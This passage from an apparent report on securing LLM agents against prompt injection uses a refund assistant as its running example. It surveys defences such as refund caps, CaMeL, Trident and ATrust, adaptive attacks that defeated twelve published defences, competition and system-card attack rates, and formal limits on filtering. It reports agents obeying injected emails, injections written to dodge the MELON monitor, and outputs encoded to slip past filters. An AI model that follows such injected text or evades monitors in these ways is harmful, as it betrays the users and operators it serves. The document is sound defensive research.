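| The company's own address sends out fraudulent links | 6 | The mail program removes links that are not on a list | Misleading or abusive text |
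| A false rule enters the notes and affects later cases | 4, 10 | Notes hold only set fields, such as order number and outcome | A wrong outcome in a field |
| False claims use up the 40 refunds and honest customers wait | 5 | A limit for each customer and order | An attacker with many accounts |
| Long emails run up the bill for the model | 8 | A daily spending limit | The assistant stops when it reaches the limit |

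The cap also creates work for staff. A retailer that issues 50,000 refunds a year handles about 137 a day, so a limit of 40 sends 97 to staff. At two minutes each, that is more than three hours of work. Raising the limit to 137 would save that time but lift the daily bound to $13,700. The company can see this trade-off when it sets a cap, which is rarely possible with a filter.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

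Fixed limits bound the damage after an attacker has taken over the model's output. Developers can also design the agent so that an email never gets that much control. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six agent designs that at least partly meet this principle, all of which give up the ability to do arbitrary tasks.

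| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action picked from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the details, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that one document misjudged |
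| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Alter the text that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Alter the content the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

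In one case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. An obvious control is a classifier that rejects off-topic messages, but it accepts or rejects each message as a whole, so an attacker can combine a real question about a sofa with an unrelated request. For this chatbot, they favour the action selector and context minimisation.

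Both would suit the refund assistant. The model would read the email and output one of four decisions: refund, refuse, ask for a photograph, or refer to a clerk. Ordinary code would carry out the decision, and a model would write the reply in a fresh context window containing only the decision and the order record. The hidden sentence about the finance department could still sway the decision, but it could not set the refund amount or reach the context used to write the reply. Neither control would stop a customer from getting $40 by lying about a leaking kettle.

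### CaMeL step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual-model and program-writing patterns and adds labels that follow the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and retests it on newer models. In the refund assistant, the trusted request would be the company's standing instruction to settle claims under its policy, and the system would run as follows.

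1. A planning model reads the instruction and the tool descriptions. It sees no emails. It writes a short program, perhaps like this:

```
email = read_email()
claim = reader("Which order? Is the item faulty?", email)
order = look_up_order(claim.order_number)
if claim.faulty:
    refund(order, order.amount_paid)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. At `reader` it hands the email to a second model, which has no tools and can only supply the answers.
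3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything calculated from a value inherits its labels, so `claim` and whatever depends on it carry the mark of the customer's email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policies. One policy might forbid sending an order record to anyone except the customer who placed the order.

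The $900 in the email can no longer affect the amount, because the planning model wrote the program before the email arrived and the program takes the amount from the order.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. CaMeL reduced average attack success from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent. They had not switched on any data policies, so the reduction came entirely from the fixed plans. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, which may only mean that the attacks were weak. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

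*Trident* tested CaMeL with data policies enabled, using GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. No attack succeeded. But even when there was no attack, the agents completed only 42 to 46 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 83 to 87 per cent without CaMeL. With CaMeL, they completed only 7 to 9 per cent of ReplanInject tasks.

The labels explain much of that loss. In the program above, `order.amount_paid` is an accurate figure from the checkout system. But the customer's email determined which order the program looked up, so the amount inherits the email's label, and a strict policy would block a legitimate refund. With GPT-4.1, this kind of refusal stopped 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 ReplanInject runs, in calls that contained nothing from the attacker. To allow the refund, the company would have to write an exception, such as one for any order that belongs to the logged-in customer, and it could get any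 exception wrong.

Security researchers call this spread of labels "label creep". *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of made-up tasks to test whether a better arrangement of agents would prevent it. Direct links between agents helped a great deal because data did not pick up labels from intermediaries. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. But the number of links to watch grows from 10 among five fully connected agents to 190 among twenty. No arrangement eliminated label creep, so some trusted process has to be able to remove labels. Because the simulation ran no language models, it shows how labels spread but gives little indication of how often a real task would fail.

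CaMeL also doesn't prevent some attacks. Untrusted data can't add a step to the plan, but it can determine which planned branch runs, as when a false "yes, it leaks" triggers the refund. Researchers call this branch steering. An attacker can also change the content of a value, such as the text of a summary, and CaMeL will use the altered value unless a policy forbids it. CaMeL treats the request it starts from as trusted, so the retailer must never use a customer's email as the request.

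### When the email has to decide what happens

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. Zhang and Lu give the example of a verification code that arrives partway through a task and that the agent has to read and use. They argue that defences with fixed rules about what to trust will discard such information. Their evidence is AgentDyn, a set of 60 long tasks and 560 attacks in which outside content often contains instructions the agent legitimately needs. With GPT-4o, CaMeL completed none of the tasks, even without an attack.

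ATrust gives the agent only the text that a small model classifies as necessary for the task. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, it reduced attack success from 37.8 to 4.4 per cent, and the agent completed 63.3 per cent of unattacked tasks, ten percentage points more than with no defence. Leaving out irrelevant text seems to help the agent complete tasks as well as protect it from attacks.

ATrust still relies on a model's judgement, though, which can be manipulated, as in other such defences. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, attack success was 3.6 per cent. When Zhang and Lu added one sentence before each injection, stating that the sources that followed were all trusted and useful, attack success rose to 12.1 per cent.

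Zhang and Lu are right about the drawbacks of fixed boundaries, at least as CaMeL draws them, but that doesn't mean a model has to move the boundary as it works. *Trident* keeps its rules fixed and lets a measured amount of information through. Its planning model never sees untrusted text but can question a second model that does. The planner can see answers from a short fixed list, while everything else stays hidden from it. A third model writes the rules from the user's request before any model reads the data. A rule can leave a value to be filled in later. For example, it might allow "one payment of at most $5,000 to this account", where the account must come from the company's own list of vendors.

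A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among four carries two. The administrator sets a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as whether a call failed. If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the random choices all stay the same, then

number of courses of action an attacker can choose between ≤ 2^(β+σ).

The researchers proved this and checked the proof by computer. For the refund assistant, the planner might query which of four kinds of complaint it has received and whether there is a photograph. The answers total three bits, so if failure signals reveal nothing more, the attacker can select among at most eight courses of action, all of which a team could read through before launch.

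Broader tasks don't get this benefit. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits on answers, and 19 bits allow 524,288 possibilities. The budgets were too high to stop any run, so the results come from the sealed text, the policies and the user's approvals.

Those results are good for this kind of task. Across four models and 45 tasks, *Trident* completed 54 to 74 per cent of attacked runs, compared with 9 to 10 per cent for CaMeL on the two models tested with both. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, and 3.4 to 4.8 per cent succeeded if the user approved everything. But the user was simulated, the researchers wrote the benchmark themselves, and they chose older models because newer ones resist these attacks unaided. Each run cost 10 to 24 cents, against 0.5 to 4.5 cents undefended, so the retailer would pay $100 to $240 a day to process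 a thousand emails.

The three hardest tasks took the form "do what this email says". When every request was approved, 14 to 28 per cent of attacks on these tasks succeeded. Three tasks are too few to give a reliable rate, but none of the designs here solves the problem they pose.

### Several agents at once

Splitting work among agents creates new boundaries, and a control that protects each agent may not protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, a second coordinated, and a third sent messages. The first two handled an injection in the database safely as data. The coordinator then pasted it into its instructions to the third agent, which treated them as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every attack that got past CaMeL in their larger test worked this way.

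The repair gives each agent one input for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter blocks tool output from entering the instruction input. No attack succeeded after this change, which lowered completion on the 112 professional tasks by only another 3.2 points on average.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried a more conventional mix of controls on six agents that analyse financial documents. They tested 14 attack routes with 50 texts each and compared four controls.

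| Control | Where it helped most | Attack success there |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages between agents | Attacks passed between agents | 31% to 2.8% |
| Checks on text entering and leaving each agent | Attacks through tool results | 43% to 9.5% |
| Tools limited by role | Attacks on the coordinating agent | 28% to 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual message patterns | Attacks on the coordinating agent | 28% to 4.5% |

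With all four controls in place, they report that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. Signing did nothing to stop attacks through tool results, and the text checks did nothing to stop attacks passed between agents, so there is a fairly strong case for choosing controls separately for each boundary.

The exact figures deserve less weight because Paul and Nandy used three models from 2024, reported the highest rate among them, and kept the attack texts fixed. Weighting their four categories by the number of routes also gives 3.2 per cent, not 4.2. The result for signing is surprisingly good, since a signature proves which agent sent a message, and an agent that an attacker has fooled would still sign the injected text.

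### Asking a person

The retailer will still want a clerk to approve some refunds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful person can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

*Trident*'s figures suggest why users tire of approving requests. The system asked for approval about once per attacked ReplanInject run, and only 6 to 9 per cent of those requests showed the attacker's call. The rest were for the task's own actions. The attacker's share would be far lower in normal use, where most runs aren't attacked. *Trident* estimates that a user who wrongly approved one bad request in ten would let through at most 0.6 per cent of attacks, but the study had no human subjects, and nobody knows whether that error rate is realistic after a month.

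Fewer, better requests would help. Each should show the clerk the amount paid, the amount requested and the destination card, taken from the company's records and not from the model's summary. Anything from the email should appear as a quotation.

The approval also has to apply to the exact action that runs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a design that issues each approval as a credential that works once and only for the exact bytes approved, so nobody can swap in a different action. In a test of 313 cases, the whole design cut attack success from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent and wrongly refused 11.1 per cent of legitimate actions. At that rate, the retailer would refuse about 15 legitimate refunds a day.

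### Data, models and tools from outside

None of these controls stops a supplier's mistake from reaching the company, though the caps on refunds would still apply. For training data, downloaded weights and tools, a team mostly relies on records, signatures and the ability to revert to an earlier version.

Provenance means recording where each dataset, model and tool came from, which version it is and who approved it. The retailer's harness can load a stored copy of each tool description, so a change by the payment company has no effect until somebody has read it (crossing 11). The retailer can also ask the model's supplier for a fixed version and rerun old cases on any new version before switching to it, although this test would miss a planted trigger.

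A signed artefact is a file with a cryptographic signature from its publisher. The signature shows that the publisher released that file, but it is reliable only while the publisher controls the signing key. Cline's attacker had the real publishing token, so a signature made automatically by the same release process might well have been valid. Users who had pinned their installation to the previous version would not have received the tampered one.

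Rollback means keeping earlier versions so that the company can return to them. For the refund assistant, this should include the notes store, with a record of which email led to each note. Staff who discover a hostile email can then delete every note that came from it without losing a month of notes on ordinary cases. They can't recall the replies the assistant has already sent, and they may not recover the refunds.

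## Testing whether the boundaries hold

A retailer that has capped its refunds and put a filter in front of its model still has to answer Shostack's fourth question, whether it did a good job. The obvious test is to attack the assistant and count how often the attacks work, which researchers call the attack success rate. This can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the second share is often far higher.

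### What to settle before testing

A success rate means little until the tester has written down who the assumed attacker is. The plan for the refund assistant might look like this.

| To settle | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Goal | A refund larger than the customer paid |
| Knowledge | The company's instructions to the model, the list of tools and the name of the filter |
| Access | One customer account with one real order, and anything that fits in an email |
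| Attempts | 200 emails, after unlimited practice on a copy |
| Success | The refund service pays, whatever the reply says |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. An attacker with the weights can calculate how each change of wording affects the output. An attacker without them may still see the probability the model gave each possible next token. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text. A customer of the refund assistant has roughly the lowest level. But the customer can also rent the same model and practise on a home-made copy of the assistant, so the company may see only the last few of several hundred attempts.

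The definition of success can change a result by a factor of two or more. In a large public competition described below, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the harmful thing in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its published success rate is 8.5 per cent because many of its replies revealed the attack. For a refund, 16 per cent would be the relevant figure, because the retailer loses $900 whether or not the reply reveals the attack.

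### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

The researchers used adaptive attackers, meaning attackers who know the defence and change the attack until it works. Every attack followed the same loop of proposing some text, scoring how close it came, keeping the best attempts and using them to write the next ones. There were four versions:

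- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to work out which changes of wording would make the desired output more likely. The researchers found these unreliable on language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, with higher rewards for those that come closer.
- Search has a language model rewrite promising earlier attempts while another model marks each result from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 queries for each scenario.
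- Human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the best automated result for each defence. Where a defence can be added to any model, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Kind of defence | How it should work | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mark the trusted text, repeat the user's request, or add a carefully optimised warning | Spotlighting 99%, prompt sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
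| Training | Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model flags suspicious text | Protect AI 90%, PromptGuard 94%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel over 80%, MELON 89% |

The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy at the task the attacker had switched it to.

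PIGuard, which stopped nearly every attack in Zhang and Lu's test, was also the most resistant filter here, but search still got past it in 71 per cent of cases. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, had also helped in Zhang and Lu's test, but it made almost no difference against an attacker who could keep trying.

MELON is a cleverer defence, but it still fails, and it fails more often when the attacker knows how it works. It runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from injected text. With Llama 3.3 as the model, search-based attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time even when the attacking model had no description of MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the real run. Given a description, the attacking model soon wrote injections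 that told the agent not to carry out the attack when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

Human attackers did better still. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the humans a little, since up to 500 people worked independently on each scenario and the program had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the program beat the other two. The collective figure is still the relevant one for a company that anybody can email.

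Most individual submissions still failed. With spotlighting in place, the share that worked ranged from 0.4 per cent on one version of GPT-5 Mini to 43.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On four of the six models, attackers did better with spotlighting than without it. The attackers were volunteers who put in uneven effort, so this probably doesn't mean that the defence helps them, but the results show little sign that it protects the models.

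### Why static tests misled

A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. Designers often build the defence from the same kind of examples, so a good score mostly shows that the defence fits the list. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2 per cent on AgentDojo, whose attacks are fixed. When Nasr and colleagues let the attack adapt in the same setting, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

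The second problem is that a fixed list of attacks goes out of date. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but searching for attacks succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. Half of those successes needed 58 queries or fewer. A tester who put a useless filter in front of GPT-5 Mini and ran the static test would have measured an attack success rate of zero and might have credited the filter.

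Many of the successful injections were also hard to filter because they contained no obvious attempt to override anything and read like routine office procedure, as the false approval from the finance department does. A filter strict enough to catch them will also block legitimate text. PIGuard already cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

Automatic scoring can mislead in the other direction. While attacking StruQ, the reinforcement learning program learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked every successful attack by hand, and any company that uses one model to score another's output should check at least a sample.

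The study ignored how much effort and computing time an attacker would need, because it aimed to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. The effort matters to a retailer, since few people would spend a week of computing time to steal a kettle. But the attacks seem to need little effort. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. A real thief's main disadvantage would be the lack of feedback, since the search program could see the agent's tool calls and, for the filters, a confidence score.

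### The public competition

In March 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from a much larger contest, which it ran with government institutes and several AI companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

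Each of the 41 scenarios let the attacker write in one place, such as an email or a code comment, during a task the agent had already begun. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection. This is fair in that a real attacker would usually know less. It is less convincing when it comes to effort, because successes on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

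One participant's attack template worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A skilled person can publish or sell a template like this for others to copy, so the average participant's success rate is a poor guide to the danger.

The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the others. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers evidently do best to practise on the toughest model available. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will make it look almost invulnerable.

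Attacks also sometimes failed when replayed on the same model they had originally worked on. A model's output is partly random, so one failed replay does not show that a supplier has fixed the problem. The retailer should run each test email several times.

More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. The competition left out filters and other outside safeguards, and most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a finished product could resist attacks better than its model did here.

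### Where models stood in 2026

Gray Swan followed the competition with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which it built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. Participants looked for attacks in 28 new scenarios where a successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as leaked data, deleted files or unintended payments. The final set has 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models.

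Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 has the fullest set of results. A system card is the safety document a developer releases with a model.

| Model | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
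| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

On a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series.

Anthropic ran this comparison and its own model came first, so the results warrant some caution. It tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and its rivals through their public services, which may include such safeguards, so this difference favoured the rivals, if anyone. The choice of attacks could matter more. Anthropic says its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable because participants had used that model to develop the attacks.

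Few published results are available to check the comparison against. A VentureBeat table from when Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were current shows that OpenAI had published one prompt injection score, for known attacks on connectors (links to outside services), and Google had published none. OpenAI's score is the kind of static result that misled people about the 12 defences.

Anthropic has since released several newer models, including Opus 5.5. The September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the weak spot as text that staff paste in themselves, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the behaviours that changed. If the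 refund assistant's harness puts each email into the user's message instead of returning it as a tool result, the scores for web pages and tools may not apply, and the retailer would need to test its own arrangement.

Cheaper models matter to a company that handles a thousand emails a day. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress in these models too, with Claude Haiku 5.5 in October.

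### Coding, browsing and desktop control

Anthropic also tested its models on coding, browsing and desktop control, where the model works a computer through its screen. For coding and desktop control, it used Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks as it goes. For browsing, it used attacks by professional testers. The table shows results for models using step-by-step reasoning, with no extra safeguards.

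| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40 scenarios) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.31% (7 of 40) |
| Desktop control | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) |
| Browsing | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |

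The models' ranking changes from row to row. Mythos 5 came second on the IPI benchmark and did well at coding, but it failed in more than half of the browsing scenarios. Sonnet 5 was the weakest of the four on the IPI benchmark and the strongest at browsing. A retailer that chose a model by its overall reputation could easily choose the wrong one for its own setting.

The settings are not directly comparable, since the attackers and the number of attempts differ. In the public competition, where the same people attacked all three kinds of agent, attacks succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time against agents that use ordinary tools, 3.1 per cent against desktop control and 2.5 per cent against coding. The refund assistant belongs to the first group.

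Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, and real attackers usually have neither advantage. That description fits the desktop control test. In the coding test, however, Shade practised on earlier models and then used what it had learned to attack Opus 5, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

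Safeguards lowered most of these rates further. Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 in coding from 0.56 to 0.18 per cent. For browsing, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and no attack on Opus 5 then succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. A company that builds its own harness around a rented model should assume the rates measured without safeguards until it has tested its own equivalents.

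### What repeated attempts add up to

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

This formula gave the earlier estimate that at least one of 14 emails would probably get past a 95 per cent filter. Published results allow a check on it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, which come from an older Gray Swan benchmark.

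| Model | One attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured figure is lower every time. For Opus 5, rounding could account for most of the gap, since a true rate of 0.15 per cent would give 2.2 per cent after 15 attempts. Rounding can't explain the difference between 99 and 63.

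The likely reason is that attempts on the same target tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 63 per cent of the cases in the older benchmark can be broken, each with a 7.5 per cent chance per attempt, and the other 37 per cent never break. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5 = 4.7 per cent. The expected success rate is 34 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after a hundred, almost exactly the measured values. Other explanations would fit three numbers as well, but if this one is right, another thousand attempts of the same kind would gain the attacker almost nothing, while a new kind of attack might break some of the remaining 37 per cent.

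Anthropic's desktop test shows the same clustering directly. Shade made 2,800 attempts on Opus 5, and about 15 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If those successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

So the formula overstates what an attacker gains by drawing more attacks from the same list, but it can badly understate what an attacker gains by learning. For GPT-5 Mini, the static success rate was zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of success for any number of attempts, yet search broke three quarters of the scenarios. The search program used the result of each query to improve its next attempt, which neither the formula nor a fixed list allows for.

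A success rate therefore describes a model and an attacker together. Opus 4.5 has at least three published rates for single attempts. The attacks that succeeded against it were 4.7 per cent of those on the older benchmark, 0.5 per cent of everything the competitors tried, and 2.5 per cent of the winning attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed. None of these rates measures how often a thief would succeed after renting the model and spending a weekend trying to get around the retailer's refund policy.

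### Which claims a test can settle

The zero for browsing led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is weaker evidence than the headline suggests, even on generous assumptions. If the scenarios were a random sample of all browsing tasks, a true failure rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce no failures one time in twenty. The sample was also not random with respect to attackers, because it contained only attacks that Anthropic's testers had thought of. The result is good evidence that Opus 5 and its safeguards stop skilled people who have ten attempts each, but little evidence about whether they would stop someone with a thousand.

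More testing would narrow the first uncertainty but not remove the second. A claim such as "no email can make the model request too large a refund" covers every possible email, so testing can disprove it with one counterexample but cannot prove it, however many attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues accept this limit and say that an evaluation can at most try hard to break a defence and fail.

A claim that a boundary holds for every input needs an argument from the design. The refund service's check on the amount has one, because a programmer can read the code and confirm that it works for every email. Nasr and colleagues relied on the same kind of argument when they left out CaMeL and similar designs, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios with the plan already fixed.

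Design arguments rest on assumptions, and those are worth testing. For the refund cap, the tester can take the model out altogether and replace it with a script that sends the worst requests anyone can think of:

- $900 on a $40 order
- two refunds of $30 on the same $40 order
- a 41st refund in one day
- the last permitted refund from two copies of the assistant at the same moment
- 40 refunds just before midnight and 40 just after

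These tests take an afternoon, require no skill at writing injections and remain valid when the company changes its model. The second test is easy to fail because each refund on its own is smaller than the amount paid.

Injection tests are still useful for choosing between models and for noticing when a new version is worse than the old one. They can also indicate how often the cap will be needed. A design argument covers only the property that somebody specified. Nobody has a comparable argument that the assistant's replies will be accurate and fair, so the retailer has to rely on test results for that.

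## Why checking inputs cannot cover open-ended behaviour

The refund service can check every request it receives because the company can define a valid request as one with a real order number and an amount no larger than the customer paid. Nobody can write a comparable definition for a customer's email.

### Inputs with a grammar

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, explain why the refund service's kind of check works. They treat a program's valid inputs as a language in the mathematical sense, meaning a set of strings. A grammar defines the set, and a parser is the code that decides whether a string belongs to it. If *L* is the language, a correct parser always finishes, and

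parse(*x*) = accept exactly when *x* is in *L*, for every *x*.

When inputs must follow a fixed format, a programmer can prove which ones a parser will accept without guessing what attackers will send. Suppose a refund service accepts only the word REFUND, a four-digit order number and an amount in dollars and cents. Its parser accepts `REFUND 5512 40.00` and rejects `REFUND 5512 as agreed with finance`, along with anything else that does not fit the pattern.

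Some input languages are too expressive for this kind of check. In the most general class, no program can correctly judge every string as valid or invalid, because it would run forever on some invalid ones. Sassaman and colleagues think designers often use such languages without realising it, and their examples include PDF, a document format that can contain small programs. They think "good enough" solutions are bound to fail, and advise designers to choose a simpler input language at the start.

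An input can also fit the grammar and still be wrong. The query in an SQL injection is valid SQL, but the application should never have sent it. `REFUND 5512 900.00` is also well formed, but the service has to look up the order to see that the amount is too high.

The retailer could restrict customers' messages to a fixed grammar by replacing the inbox with a form that has menus for the order, the fault and the remedy, but then it would hardly need a language model. It uses one because customers describe problems the menus would not cover, and any grammar loose enough to accept those complaints will also accept dishonest ones.

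### The same sentence in two situations

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives an example very close to the $900 kettle. Someone emails an agent to ask for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the department head really approved it, but the email is worded the same either way.

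They turn this into a short proof. Imagine one situation in which the approval is real and another in which an attacker invented it, and suppose that every check available to the agent gives the same result in both. The agent then has to pay with the same probability *q* in both situations, so

share of honest requests refused = 1 − *q*

share of fraudulent requests paid = *q*

and the two errors always add up to 1. An agent that pays 95 per cent of the honest requests also pays 95 per cent of the fraudulent ones that look identical. Training can change *q*, but not the sum.

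The proof does not show that a particular system faces such a pair of situations, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. If the harness looks up approvals in the finance department's own records, it can distinguish the two situations. But each lookup can check only one kind of claim, and some claims, such as whether a kettle leaks, are not recorded in any database.

They also tested whether filters and models can make this kind of judgement. They generated 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that somebody had authorised the user's email assistant to act or made an ordinary request. Two of Meta's injection filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test is slightly unfair to the filters, which look for typical injection wording and saw only the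 email. But it illustrates the limits of checking inputs well, because the fact that made a reply improper was in the user's instructions and not in the email.

Models that saw both also did badly. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply to 54.0 per cent of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8 per cent of the others. SecAlign-70B, a Llama model with extra training against injection, replied to 88.2 and 85.1 per cent respectively. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training covered typical injection patterns but not the question of what the user had permitted.

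An agent could avoid the problem by ignoring all outside content, but then it would also ignore genuine approvals. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well on existing benchmarks this way, because the tasks seldom require the agent to act on what it reads while working. They built a benchmark of tasks that do require it, and none of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

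### What the proofs about filters and models assume

Other researchers have looked for limits that hold even when nobody disputes the facts. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) offers two arguments against filtering text by its meaning.

One argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. If some programs have a certain property in what they do and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. So no filter can decide for every piece of code whether it is malicious. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers. It also does not rule out a filter that is right about most programs, or one that rejects everything it cannot prove harmless. Because the theorem is about programs, it matters more for a coding agent than for the refund assistant.

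The other argument covers text of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its reply into any reversible code a user describes, that the user can decode it, and that a filter must treat a coded version of forbidden text as forbidden. For any reply the filter allows, some code turns a forbidden text into that reply. For example, "Your refund is on its way" could stand for another customer's address. A filter that checks only the reply cannot rule this out, so it has to allow everything or forbid everything.

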